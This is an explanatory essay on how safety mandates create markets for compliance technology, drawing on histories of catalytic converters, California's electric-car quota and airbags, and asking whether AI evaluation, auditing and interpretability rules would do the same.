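# Do safety mandates create markets for safety technology, and would AI follow?

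## How could a safety rule create a market?

A safety mandate is a legal requirement that a product or its maker meet a safety, health or pollution condition. Companies often do not make what they need to comply, so they buy it. For example, carmakers buy catalytic converters to clean exhaust, power plants buy scrubbers to take sulphur out of their smoke, and drug companies pay contract researchers to run clinical trials. The sellers form an industry, and the rule may be the main reason they have customers.

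Economists have long studied whether safety rules improve technology, and who gains when they do. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI), where a law could require developers to buy or perform three kinds of work: evaluation, auditing and interpretability. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer or system meets stated criteria. Interpretability covers methods for working out what happens inside a model from its internal activity.

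### Why buyers leave safety unbought

Much of the benefit of safety goes to people other than the buyer. A driver who pays extra for a cleaner car breathes almost the same air as before, because air quality depends on millions of other cars. Phil Myers, who headed the Society for Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that the government had to steer the market by regulation because drivers would not voluntarily pay extra for a cleaner car (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

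People may not accept a pollution control repair even when it is free. Time's *For want of a foolproof $20 part, a $3 million expense*, an article about a recall by the American carmaker AMC, reported that owners usually responded less often to recalls for emission problems than to recalls for other defects, even though the repair was free. Owners apparently believed that a failed pollution control would improve their mileage.

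In other cases the buyer would benefit but cannot judge how good the product is. A patient cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it works, and a driver learns how good an airbag is only in a crash. If good and bad products look alike, buyers will not pay more for the good one, so a maker that spends more on safety has higher costs but no extra revenue. People do pay for safety that protects them and that they can check. But when the benefit goes to strangers or buyers cannot check it, firms can expect few sales of a safety device, so few develop one.

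### Four ways to write the rule

A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose the method. *How Green Should Environmental Regulators Be?* (Heyes and Kapur, 2010) gives the example of a 2007 limit on the noise of aircraft landing at Heathrow and Gatwick. A design standard prescribes a particular device or method, such as a law that required one specified type of seat belt in every car would do. A process requirement makes firms follow a procedure, such as a test, a report or an audit, but sets no level of safety that the product must reach. For example, a law might require a toy maker to test each toy and file the result, whatever it is.

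A technology-forcing rule requires something that existing technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost. It usually sets an ambitious performance standard and a deadline. Under the US Clean Air Act, cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars, according to a 1973 decision by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The US Supreme Court used the term in a 1976 case about sulphur dioxide limits in Missouri, calling one of the Act's three-year deadlines "central to the regulatory scheme of technology forcing". Congress meant to make polluters develop devices that might at first look infeasible, according to the summary of the case in Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (2011).

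The wording of the rule matters a great deal to a supplier. A design standard that names the supplier's device almost guarantees sales, but removes most of the reason to look for a better device. Under a performance standard, the supplier must compete with other methods, including any that the regulated firms devise themselves. Under a process requirement, the supplier sells tests or audits, and a customer that only needs the paperwork has reason to pick the cheapest test the regulator will accept.

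### From the rule to the sale

A binding rule creates demand for the required equipment because a carmaker can't sell its cars without it. The carmaker will then pay up to the cost of the next cheapest way to comply, or of leaving the market, regardless of what drivers would pay for clean air.

Suppliers then have to guess how large the demand will be and how long it will last. Development starts years before the first order, so this guess matters more than the text of the law. Suppliers who expect enough sales spend money on research, tooling and staff. Their unit costs fall as total output grows, a pattern economists plot as an experience curve. If each doubling of total output cut the unit cost by 15%, a device that cost $100 at the millionth unit would cost about $61 at the eight-millionth. Cheaper compliance lets the regulator tighten the rule at a tolerable price, which increases demand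 again. Myers expected something like this in 1970. He wanted engineers to oppose any hard emissions standard because he thought innovation would make ever higher standards feasible.

Any step in this chain can fail, and an obvious risk is that suppliers guess wrong about whether the rule will take effect on time. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA's administrator to suspend the 1975 car standards for one year, on conditions that included good-faith efforts by the manufacturers and a showing that effective technology was not available. Carmakers benefit from such a clause if the technology looks unready, which is the opposite of what suppliers want, so suppliers have to guess which side the regulator will believe.

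### When is it worth investing?

A rough calculation puts these considerations together. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product. Let *p* be the chance that the rule takes effect and the regulator enforces it, *N* the number of units sold a year, *m* the supplier's margin on each unit, *T* the number of years the sales last, and *F* the cost of development. A supplier that cares only about expected profit invests if

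*p* × *N* × *m* × *T* > *F*.

Suppose a rule covers 10 million new cars a year, a supplier would earn $20 per car for three years, and development costs $50 million. If the rule is enforced, the supplier earns $600 million. It should therefore invest if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 50/600, or about 8%, so investing may be worthwhile even when most people in the industry expect the rule to collapse.

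If there were no rule and 10,000 buyers a year still wanted the device, three years of sales would bring in $600,000, a little over 1% of the development cost. Even if the supplier were certain of those sales, it would need a margin of nearly $1,700 a unit to break even, so it would not build the device.

Small changes in the assumptions move the 8% quite a lot:

| Change to the illustrative case | Chance of enforcement needed |
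|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| A one-year delay leaves two years of sales | 12.5% |
| Two suppliers split the market equally | 17% |
| The research has only a one-in-four chance of working | 33% |
| Twelve suppliers split the market equally | 100% |

The formula leaves out interest, taxes and fear of ruin, all of which push the threshold up. It also implies that a supplier with few buyers needs a larger margin from each. Only a few companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. If a rule covered ten of them and enforcement were certain, the supplier would recover the same $50 million of development spending only if each developer brought in a margin of about $1.7 million a year for three years.

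### Entry, bargaining and imitation

The rule also affects the margin, which the calculation takes as given. *Spillovers in the development of new pollution abatement technology* (Greaker, 2006) models a polluting industry that buys its pollution control from separate engineering firms. In the fuller working-paper version, *Industrial Competitiveness and Diffusion of New Pollution Abatement Technology* (2004), each engineering firm pays a fixed cost before it can sell anything. Under a lax rule, demand is small, few firms enter, and they charge a high mark-up to recover that cost. A strict rule increases demand and draws in more firms, and in the examples Greaker solves, the price of pollution control falls.

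A tighter cap on emissions therefore affects the polluter's costs in two ways. The polluter needs more pollution control for each extra unit of output, but pays less for each unit of control. In Greaker's numerical example, the polluter's marginal cost rises if suppliers learn nothing from one another, because the extra quantity outweighs the lower price. If each entrant makes entry even slightly cheaper for the rest, marginal cost falls as the cap tightens from 7.5 units of emissions to 4.

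In Greaker's model, all of the benefit comes from a larger market and lower mark-ups. Suppliers do not invent better equipment as their numbers grow. The benefit mostly disappears where entry is cheap, since many suppliers would enter under any rule, and it weakens where suppliers sell worldwide, since foreign competitors also get the cheaper equipment. In the example, two governments that each regulated their own exporter chose an 88% cut in emissions when suppliers sold only at home and a 63% cut when suppliers sold in one world market.

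Heyes and Kapur, whose model appeared in its journal form as *Regulatory attitudes and environmental innovation* (2011), ask who does the inventing. A polluter can develop its own method or license one from an outside specialist. They cite an estimate that outsiders take out 80% of the world's patents on pollution control, so the outsider is no side character. If the outsider's method is cheaper, the licence fee is

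fee = *a* × *β* × (*c*ᵢ − *c*ₒ),

where *a* is the amount of pollution control the regulator requires, *c*ᵢ and *c*ₒ are the unit costs of the polluter's and the outsider's methods, and *β* is the share of the saving that the outsider can bargain for.

A regulator who puts more weight on the environment requires more pollution control. This raises the fee the outsider can charge and gives it more reason to invest. The polluter also has more reason to invest, even if it expects to buy the outsider's technology, because a better method of its own lets it negotiate a lower fee. That defensive research reduces the outsider's return. Heyes and Kapur find that a greener regulator increases the polluter's own research, but that the outsider's research, and with it the quality of the best technology available, could go up or down. They expect one supplier facing many polluters to have strong reasons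 to invest, and several suppliers competing for a single polluter to have weaker ones.

A technology-forcing regulator commits to a target in advance, but in this model the regulator sets the standard after seeing what technology exists. A polluter that finds a cheaper way to reduce pollution can therefore expect a stricter standard, so it holds back on research. Economists call this the regulatory ratchet. An outside supplier gains from a stricter standard because it sells more, and with enough bargaining power it may spend more on research than is good for society.

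Imitation weakens the incentive to invent. Fischer, Parry and Pizer (2003), in *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous*, found that the ranking of environmental policies can depend crucially on how easily other firms can copy an invention. This is because no firm will pay more for the original than the extra value it offers over the best free copy. In the simulations in their working paper (Fischer, Parry and Pizer, 1998), one inventor and 99 other polluters face an emissions tax. If copying is impossible, the inventor does as much research as a social planner would choose. As copies approach the quality of the original, research falls almost to nothing. They note that studies of commercial inventions suggest inventors keep about half of the gains on average, with wide variation. If the inventor kept half, the threshold in the illustrative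 case would rise from 8% to 17%.

Fischer and colleagues compare taxes and tradable permits, so their results may not all apply to mandates, but one probably does. Under a tax, firms clean up more when cleaning up gets cheaper, so a better device has a bigger market. Under a fixed number of permits, firms don't clean up more, and when copying is impossible, the amount of research in the simulations is less than 60% of the amount under the tax. A performance standard that never changes has the same weakness, because once everyone meets it, a better device can sell only by being cheaper.

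Theory alone does not settle whether a stricter rule makes suppliers invent more, because the answer depends on who keeps the savings, how costly entry is, and whether the regulator moves before or after the inventor. Gessner (2025), in *Shifting Gears*, found that it did for suppliers to carmakers under the European Union's carbon dioxide standard, which required average emissions from new cars to fall from 130 grams per kilometre in 2015 to 95 in 2020. After the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015, drivers turned away from diesel cars, which left manufacturers that had relied on diesel further from the target. Gessner used that shock to separate the effect of the rule from other influences on suppliers. A one-percentage-point increase in stringency for a supplier's customers led the supplier to file about 11% more patent applications on low- and zero-emission vehicles the following year,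 or 1.34 extra for the average firm. The increase came from suppliers that already had expertise in the field. This is good evidence that pressure on buyers reaches sellers, at least where the two have long-standing ties, though a patent application may not lead to a cleaner car.

### Who gains, and in what sense

People who say a mandate "worked" may be referring to any of four outcomes. The first is supplier revenue, which is what regulated companies pay for compliance. The second is technical progress, which means that devices or methods get better or cheaper. The third is actual safety, which means fewer deaths, injuries and illnesses, or less pollution. The fourth is the regulated firms' own profit after paying to comply.

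In Heyes and Kapur's model, a cheaper way to control pollution can raise the polluter's total bill. Suppose the benefit of pollution control grows with the logarithm of the amount required, one of the forms their model allows. A regulator who balances marginal benefit against marginal cost will then double the required amount whenever the unit cost halves. Take a polluter that spends $100 million a year using its own method (the dollar figures are again illustrative). An outside supplier invents a method at half the unit cost, and the regulator doubles the standard. Meeting the new standard costs $100 million with the new method and would cost $200 million with the old one, so the two firms can bargain over a saving of $100 million. If they split it evenly, the polluter pays the supplier a fee of $50 million, and its total bill rises to $150 million.

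The technology has improved, pollution control has doubled, and the supplier has $50 million a year in new revenue, but the polluter is $50 million worse off. If the polluter had invented the method itself, the standard would still have doubled and its bill would have stayed at $100 million, leaving no savings to pay for the research.

A safety rule can bring suppliers revenue without improving the technology. They can sell the same mediocre device for decades, or sell tests and certificates that leave the product as dangerous as it was. Revenue also doesn't guarantee profit. In Greaker's model, new firms keep entering until sales only just cover costs.

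Much of the argument about regulated firms' profits goes back to Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, who wrote in 1991 that strict environmental rules often improve a company's position against its rivals. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three versions of his claim. In the weak version, well-designed regulation stimulates innovation. In the narrow version, flexible rules do so better than prescriptive ones. In the strong version, the gains from that innovation can exceed the cost of compliance.

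Economists objected mainly to the strong version, arguing that a profit-maximising firm would already have found any profitable way to cut pollution. Porter answered that firms do not always make optimal choices, and that a rule can draw managers' attention to waste they had overlooked. Later theorists added that some managers put off worthwhile investments, and that some firms do too little research because competitors would copy the results.

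Greaker's model of the supplier market also produces a Porter-like result, without assuming that firms overlook profits, but the result is weaker than the strong version. A polluter in the model can be better off under a strict cap than under a moderate one, because the strict cap attracts enough suppliers to make pollution control cheap. The polluter would spend even less with no cap, because it would buy no pollution control.

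## Did car emission limits create the catalytic converter industry?

A catalytic converter is a canister in a car's exhaust system containing a catalyst, which speeds up the reactions that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. No mass-produced car on the American market had one before the 1975 model year, but almost every new car did by the early 1980s. This change followed the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, which Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls probably the most famous technology-forcing law in US history. But the basic idea is older than the law, as chemical companies had been trying to sell converters to carmakers since the early 1960s.

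### Converters before the law

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, showed that car exhaust was a key contributor to smog in Southern California. American carmakers set up a joint research committee in 1955. Two years later its researchers reported that catalytic converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) from exhaust, but warned readers not to expect them on cars soon (Dexter, 1979, *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history for the US transport department). The devices had trouble with heat, size and slow warm-up, and lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

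California tried first, with a 1963 law that let the state require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of certifying that practical systems were available at reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit such controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices. Three were converters from teams of outside firms, including the chemical company W. R. Grace and Universal Oil Products (UOP), a maker of catalysts for oil refineries. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices for the 1966 model year.

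The carmakers did not use converters. They changed the carburettor settings and the spark timing, and all but Chrysler added an air pump. Chrysler's system cost less than the suppliers' devices, and the other carmakers' systems cost about the same as the suppliers'. The suppliers had shown that the limits were achievable, which forced the carmakers to act a year earlier than they wanted. The suppliers then lost the whole market to the carmakers, a risk for any supplier under a performance standard.

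### The 90% cuts

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. Federal appeals judges on the D.C. Circuit cited the suit as background in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on the carmakers' later request for more time. They also quoted the health secretary's 1967 remark that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand".

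The 1970 amendments went much further than California had. The EPA translated the 90% cuts for 1975 cars into limits of 0.41 grams a mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide. A 90% cut in nitrogen oxides, to 0.4 grams a mile, was due in 1976. Cars had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles. Congress set a performance standard and didn't require a particular device, but adjusting the engine was no longer likely to be enough.

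### What the two kinds of catalyst do

The first converters were oxidation catalysts. Platinum, often combined with palladium, helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen in the exhaust to form carbon dioxide and water. The EPA estimated in 1973 that even a mediocre catalyst could destroy about 80% of the carbon monoxide and half of the hydrocarbons passing through it. These catalysts did not remove nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen rather than gain it.

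A three-way catalyst adds rhodium, another metal of the platinum group, and deals with all three pollutants at once. In one of the main reactions, carbon monoxide takes the oxygen from nitric oxide:

2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂.

A three-way catalytic converter works well only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen instead of with the nitrogen oxides, which then remain in the exhaust. With more fuel, there is too little oxygen to oxidise the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture steady enough, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that continually corrected the fuel supply. Johnson notes that nobody at the time expected the emission and safety rules of the 1970s to turn the car into a computerised machine.

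Both kinds of converter also needed unleaded petrol, because lead poisons the catalyst and would soon have made the converters fail. The EPA therefore had to regulate fuel as well as cars. Its rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters began in 1974, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

### What the suppliers already knew

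Most of the core technology came from outside the car industry. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, said it began work on car converters in 1964. UOP had started in 1957. The German company Bosch developed the oxygen sensor and the fuel injection that made the first three-way system work. Dexter argues that outsiders led because the problem was one of chemistry and precious metals, and because they had no other car products whose sales they could lose by annoying carmakers. Carmakers also spent heavily. One observer estimated that General Motors (GM) invested about $215 million in oxidation converters.

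Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals firm, set up a catalyst research group in 1962 to find new uses for platinum, according to Tao, Garnsey and colleagues (2009) in *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation*. The group learned to clean waste gas from nitric acid plants and to remove odours from food factories. It watched the American car market but stayed out of the Californian contest that the other suppliers lost. The company's board approved a plan for car catalysts only after the 1970 amendments, with full production to follow within three years.

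The company still had to solve new problems. A factory chimney stays at a fairly steady temperature, but a car exhaust shakes, pulses and can reach 1,000°C. Early ceramic honeycombs, which carry the metal on the walls of many narrow channels, could not withstand these conditions. In 1972 Corning, an American glass and ceramics company, produced a support that could. Johnson Matthey then worked out how to coat the honeycombs on a moving production line without blocking the channels.

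Tao and colleagues rely largely on interviews with Gary Acres, who led Johnson Matthey's catalyst research, and on his publications. They credit the company with the first automotive catalytic converter, which is hard to reconcile with California's certification of three converters in 1964. Their account of the timing is more convincing. Johnson Matthey had the chemistry before the law, and it moved into cars because the law gave it a reason to adapt the chemistry, test it on engines and build factories.

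### Suppliers as witnesses

In early 1972 five carmakers applied for the one-year delay the law allowed, and the EPA held hearings that April. The carmakers said nothing was ready for mass production. This put the agency in a difficult position because the companies asking for the delay also held most of the information about whether they needed it.

The EPA therefore subpoenaed the suppliers as well. Catalyst and reactor makers had run 116 of the 500 test cars in the evidence. (A reactor burns off pollutants in the exhaust without a catalyst.) Engelhard testified that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road and that it saw no reason the device could not last 50,000. Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Johnson Matthey's American subsidiary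 also presented results from cars tested with Ricardo, a British engineering consultancy. In May, William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused the delay.

His evidence was weaker than that refusal suggests. Only one of the 500 cars had met both limits, and none had run 50,000 miles, so the EPA had to adjust the test results and project them forward. The suppliers also had an obvious interest in saying that converters worked. Ford's purchasing was a better indication of what the industry believed. By the autumn of 1972, Ford had contracted with Engelhard for up to 60% of the converters it would need for the 1975 to 1977 model years, while its officials continued to dispute Engelhard's tests in public.

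Testifying against a customer was risky. Engelhard officials said Chrysler dropped their company as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler's position. Chrysler said it switched to UOP for economic reasons.

In February 1973 the appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA, and after new hearings Ruckelshaus granted the delay. His reasons appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Converters had improved a great deal in a year, and he now thought that cars making up at least 66% of sales could meet the original limits, including 93% of GM's sales, 55% of Ford's and none of Chrysler's. His main worry was production, because nobody had made ten million converters in a year.

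This time the suppliers' testimony helped the carmakers. Walker Manufacturing, which made converter canisters, warned strongly of production failures, and W. R. Grace gave a milder warning. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted such claims from carmakers alone, but he gave them weight because they came from companies that would lose money from a delay. This was sensible, because suppliers have a financial interest in saying that their technology is ready, so they are probably telling the truth when they say it needs another year.

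Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, treats the hearings as a way for the regulator to produce knowledge for itself, carmakers, suppliers and consumer advocates. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue more generally that how regulators carry out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects the technology that follows. They compare the emission limits with American car safety rules, under which airbags took almost twenty years to arrive.

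### Delay and adoption

When Ruckelshaus suspended the rule for a year, he set interim limits that would force converters onto new cars in California, about a tenth of the national market. He set looser limits elsewhere, which he expected most models to meet without converters. Carmakers could then learn to mass-produce converters before they had to install them on every new car.

Carmakers fitted far more converters than required. For the 1975 model year, GM put them on all of its cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%, according to Dexter. A 1975 speech in the Congressional Record put GM's share at 85% and said the company had called converters "really out of the question" two years earlier. Carmakers changed course mainly to save fuel. Until then, engineers had reduced emissions by detuning the engine, which wasted petrol. A converter cleaned the exhaust afterwards, so they could tune the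 engine for efficiency again. GM had the worst fuel economy of any American carmaker in 1974 and a large investment to recover. It told Congress that the fuel savings would cover the converter's $150 price. Ford and Chrysler, meanwhile, were asking Congress to freeze the 1974 limits.

The catalyst makers now had their market. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that the catalyst would cost $57 a car. At that price, ten million cars a year would bring in $570 million, compared with UOP's total sales of about $700 million. Some of the revenue went to two mining companies in South Africa, which supplied all the platinum-group metals in American carmakers' converters.

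Carmakers took longer to control nitrogen oxides. In early 1975 GM's vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 Californian regulators announced that Volvos fitted with one, using an Engelhard catalyst and Bosch controls, had averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides. The cars met every limit in the 1970 law and used less fuel than the more polluting Volvos on sale in other states. Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab faced a rising currency and labour costs that were rising fast, and they hoped that better technology would protect their American sales.

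Congress was then debating whether to weaken or drop the nitrogen oxide limit, and Dexter thinks the Volvo results helped keep the rules strict. But in 1977 Congress postponed the limits again and relaxed the original nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
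|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Limits under the 1970 law | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits after the 1977 amendments | 0.41 (1980) | 3.4 (1981) | 1.0 (1981) |

The rule therefore missed its deadlines by five years or more and did not achieve its original nitrogen oxide limit in this period. It still changed cars greatly, and by about 2001 new ones emitted over 95% less of each pollutant than cars without controls. The EPA put the cost of the 90% cut at roughly $746 a car, which is far above the early estimates but covers the whole control system.

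The limits also favoured one technology over others. Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine that used extra air to burn fuel more completely. Both engines had trouble meeting the tighter nitrogen oxide limits, because hot, efficient combustion produces more of that pollutant. Chrysler cut its planned output of lean-burn cars for 1976 from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers blamed the regulations more than the engineering. Dexter wondered whether the success of the three-way converter had held back alternatives that might eventually have been better.

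### Did invention rise with the limits?

The history is good evidence that the law created the market. Carmakers refused working converters in 1964, then bought them by the million once the limits were tight enough. It is harder to tell from a few companies' stories how much extra invention the law caused. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) studied this by counting patents in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*. Their 2007 working paper gives the details.

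The researchers searched US patents by keyword and technical class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, and found 2,098 patents on car emission control that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the control equipment on each car. They then tested whether companies applied for more patents when costs had been higher, allowing for the overall trend in car patents and, in some versions, for lasting differences between companies.

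Among both carmakers and suppliers, patenting rose with compliance cost in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two most demanding laws. It rose roughly twenty times as much per extra dollar of cost in the first period. In between, when the rules were delayed or unchanged, patents fell below 50 a year and stayed there until the late 1980s. The decline began in the mid-1970s, before the limits reached full strength, perhaps because companies had already worked out the three-way catalyst. If so, companies invented the technology in response to the announced limits, and enforcement mostly led to sales.

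Lee and colleagues also asked whether American rules gave American companies a lead. They looked at GM, Ford, Engelhard, W. R. Grace, Corning and UOP, and accounted for foreign companies' patents. The six companies became relatively more inventive, but only in the early 1970s, and some versions of the test showed no significant effect.

The study has no comparison group of similar companies that escaped the rules, so something else in the same years, such as the 1973 oil crisis, could explain part of the pattern. Each period covers only four or five years, and the researchers assumed that equipment costs stayed flat from 1970 to 1972, so the result for the early 1970s depends on very few different cost figures. Equipment cost is also a flawed measure of strictness, because an invention that made compliance cheaper would make the rule look weaker. The researchers could not tell whether companies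 had funded their emissions work with money taken from other research. The patents fit the history well, but on their own they would be weak evidence that the rules caused the inventions.

### Two recent tests

Gessner's study of the European carbon dioxide standard addresses causation more directly. Gessner estimated the 11% rise in clean-vehicle patents by comparing suppliers under the same law whose customers had relied on diesel to different degrees before Volkswagen's test cheating came to light. Diesel's share of the European car market then fell from over half in 2014 to 34% in 2019. The comparison is fair if suppliers to diesel-heavy carmakers were not already moving towards electric technology for some other reason. Gessner checked for earlier differences in patenting and for the effects of fuel prices and of the scandal on suppliers' finances, and none of these explained the result.

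Gessner also found that the standard changed which suppliers carmakers bought from. With one percentage point more pressure, a carmaker was about half a percentage point more likely to start buying from a given supplier with expertise in both clean vehicles and cleaner engines. The estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for how far each supplier had already specialised in clean technology. He found no such effect for suppliers without patents. This pattern resembles the 1970s, when the business went to companies that already understood catalysts. He found no clear change in patents on conventional engines.

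Besides imposing a mandate, a government can push carmakers by taxing fuel so that drivers demand better cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, compared the two policies using companies' patents from 2000 to 2016. They counted only inventions patented in Europe, the United States and Japan, which screens out many trivial ones.

Their measure of strictness is the yearly improvement that the average carmaker still needs:

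stringency = (current average emissions − target) ÷ years until enforcement.

If the average carmaker emits 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and must reach 95 in five years, the stringency is 7 grams a year. If it has already reached 100, the stringency of the same law is only 1 gram a year, and at 95 it is zero. Two earlier studies found that car standards had no effect on green patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh argue that those studies measured stringency by the level of the standard and covered years when it mostly required nothing new.

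With the new measure, tighter standards led to more patents on electric and hydrogen vehicles. Fuel taxes also encouraged clean inventions, but the effect of standards was stronger and more consistent. The study did not compare the costs of the two policies, so it does not show that standards are better overall. It also lacks a sudden shock like the one Gessner used, so unmeasured differences between countries or companies are more of a worry. Neither policy reduced patents on conventional engines, although higher fuel prices before tax did.

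### The electric-car quota

California's zero-emission vehicle rule of 1990 is a counterexample. It required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. In 1996 the state dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 because the batteries were not good enough. Later revisions let carmakers meet most of the 2003 quota with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. GM leased about 1,100 of its electric EV1s, then took them back and crushed most of them.

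The sales quota for electric cars was as clear as the 1970 limits, and it came from a regulator with a long record of enforcing emission rules. But in 1972 a few test cars were already close to the limits, and the converter was an extra part that cost a small fraction of the price of the car. Drivers hardly noticed it, except perhaps when buying petrol. Electric cars in the 1990s cost more and needed recharging after a short trip. Carmakers also could not meet the quota just by installing a part, because drivers had to choose to buy the cars.

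Defenders of the rule say it brought benefits later. Lee and colleagues credit Californian regulation with pushing carmakers towards a radically different drivetrain. The programme survived in its weaker form and let companies that exceeded their electric-car quota sell credits to other carmakers. Tesla earned useful revenue this way in its early years. However, the lithium-ion batteries that made modern electric cars practical first reached the market in consumer electronics, independently of California's quota.

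The timing also supports the sceptics. The world had only about 17,000 electric passenger cars in 2010, twenty years after California's rule, and more than 40 million in 2023. Rozendaal and Vollebergh link the rise in research on electric cars to changes in American and European standards around 2010. California's rule may have kept some engineers and suppliers in the field until then, and the credits probably helped Tesla. But a supplier that invested in 1990 because of the 1998 quota would still have had few customers in 2010.

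## Why did airbags take almost twenty years to arrive?

In November 1970, the US government ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically in a crash. A few weeks later, Congress passed the emission limits that led to the catalytic converter. Most new cars had a converter by the 1975 model year, but airbags did not become common until the early 1990s. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the two rules close to an ideal natural experiment because the industry, the period and the national government were the same. But the devices and the agencies differed, and scholars disagree about whether the technology, the regulators or the buyers delayed airbags.

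An airbag is a fabric bag folded into the steering wheel or dashboard. When a sensor detects a crash, an inflator fills the bag with gas in a fraction of a second, so the occupant hits the bag instead of the car's interior. An inventor applied for a patent on the idea in 1952, and by 1966 Ford was developing it with a parts maker, Eaton, Yale and Towne.

### A deadline that kept moving

The rule was part of Standard 208, written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It required a passive restraint, meaning one that works without the occupant doing anything. Carmakers had to show that a dummy would escape certain injuries in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. This performance standard did not require airbags, but officials had them in mind, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a detailed history of the rule. Few Americans wore seat belts, so officials wanted a restraint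 that did not depend on habit. Albaum sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported his study.

In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon about the cost of federal rules. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the transportation secretary stop the airbag regulations. That October NHTSA gave carmakers two more years if they fitted an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts.

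In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA could demand technology that did not yet exist, but rejected the agency's crash test. The dummy's neck was not flexible enough and its head had no exact specification, so tests were not repeatable. In August 1973 NHTSA adopted a better dummy, which General Motors (GM) had helped develop.

The interlock got people to wear belts, but they hated it. In a survey by the insurers' institute, 44% of drivers with an interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of drivers whose cars had only a buzzer and a light. Congress banned the interlock requirement in October 1974, after members told stories of stranded motorists. It also gave itself the power to reject any future rule that required something other than seat belts.

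| Decision | Deadline for passive restraints |
|---|---|
| November 1970 | Front seats by July 1973, other seats by July 1974 |
| October 1971 | August 1975, with interlocks in the meantime |
| 1977 | All new cars by September 1983 |
| October 1981 | None |
| 1984 | 10% of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |
| 1991 (act of Congress) | Airbags in all cars built from September 1997 |

### GM's ten thousand cars

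GM took the first rule seriously. It put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from Eaton, and planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for 1974 and a million for 1975. It then cut those plans to 50,000 and 100,000, saying that NHTSA had settled on a crash-test dummy too late. It sold about 10,000 cars with airbags over three model years, then stopped. GM said in 1975 that it had spent $60 million on the project, or about $6,000 for each car sold, and had also lost $250 on every system.

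GM offered airbags only on large cars, which few people wanted after the oil embargo of 1973, and Albaum says it made no serious effort to promote them. When GM surveyed 475 buyers of large Oldsmobiles, 68% knew something about the option and 3% had bought it. About a third were very interested in an airbag at $100, but only 1% at $300. Other surveys had very different results. About half of the people in a 1971 GM study preferred airbags after watching films of them, compared with 3% in a Chrysler study that presented a long list of disadvantages.

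The suppliers had counted more on the rule than on these buyers. Albaum reports that by May 1975, five potential suppliers, including Allied Chemical and Eaton, had halted production, and most had stopped putting new money into research. Allied expected to make very few airbags unless the government required them.

### Rescission and rescue

A new administration issued another rule in 1977. It faced legal challenges from opposite sides, as the federal judge Wright described in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). By then carmakers had found a cheaper way to comply, the automatic seat belt, which wraps around the occupant when the door closes. NHTSA had expected airbags in 62% of new cars under the 1977 rule, but by 1981 it expected them in 1%.

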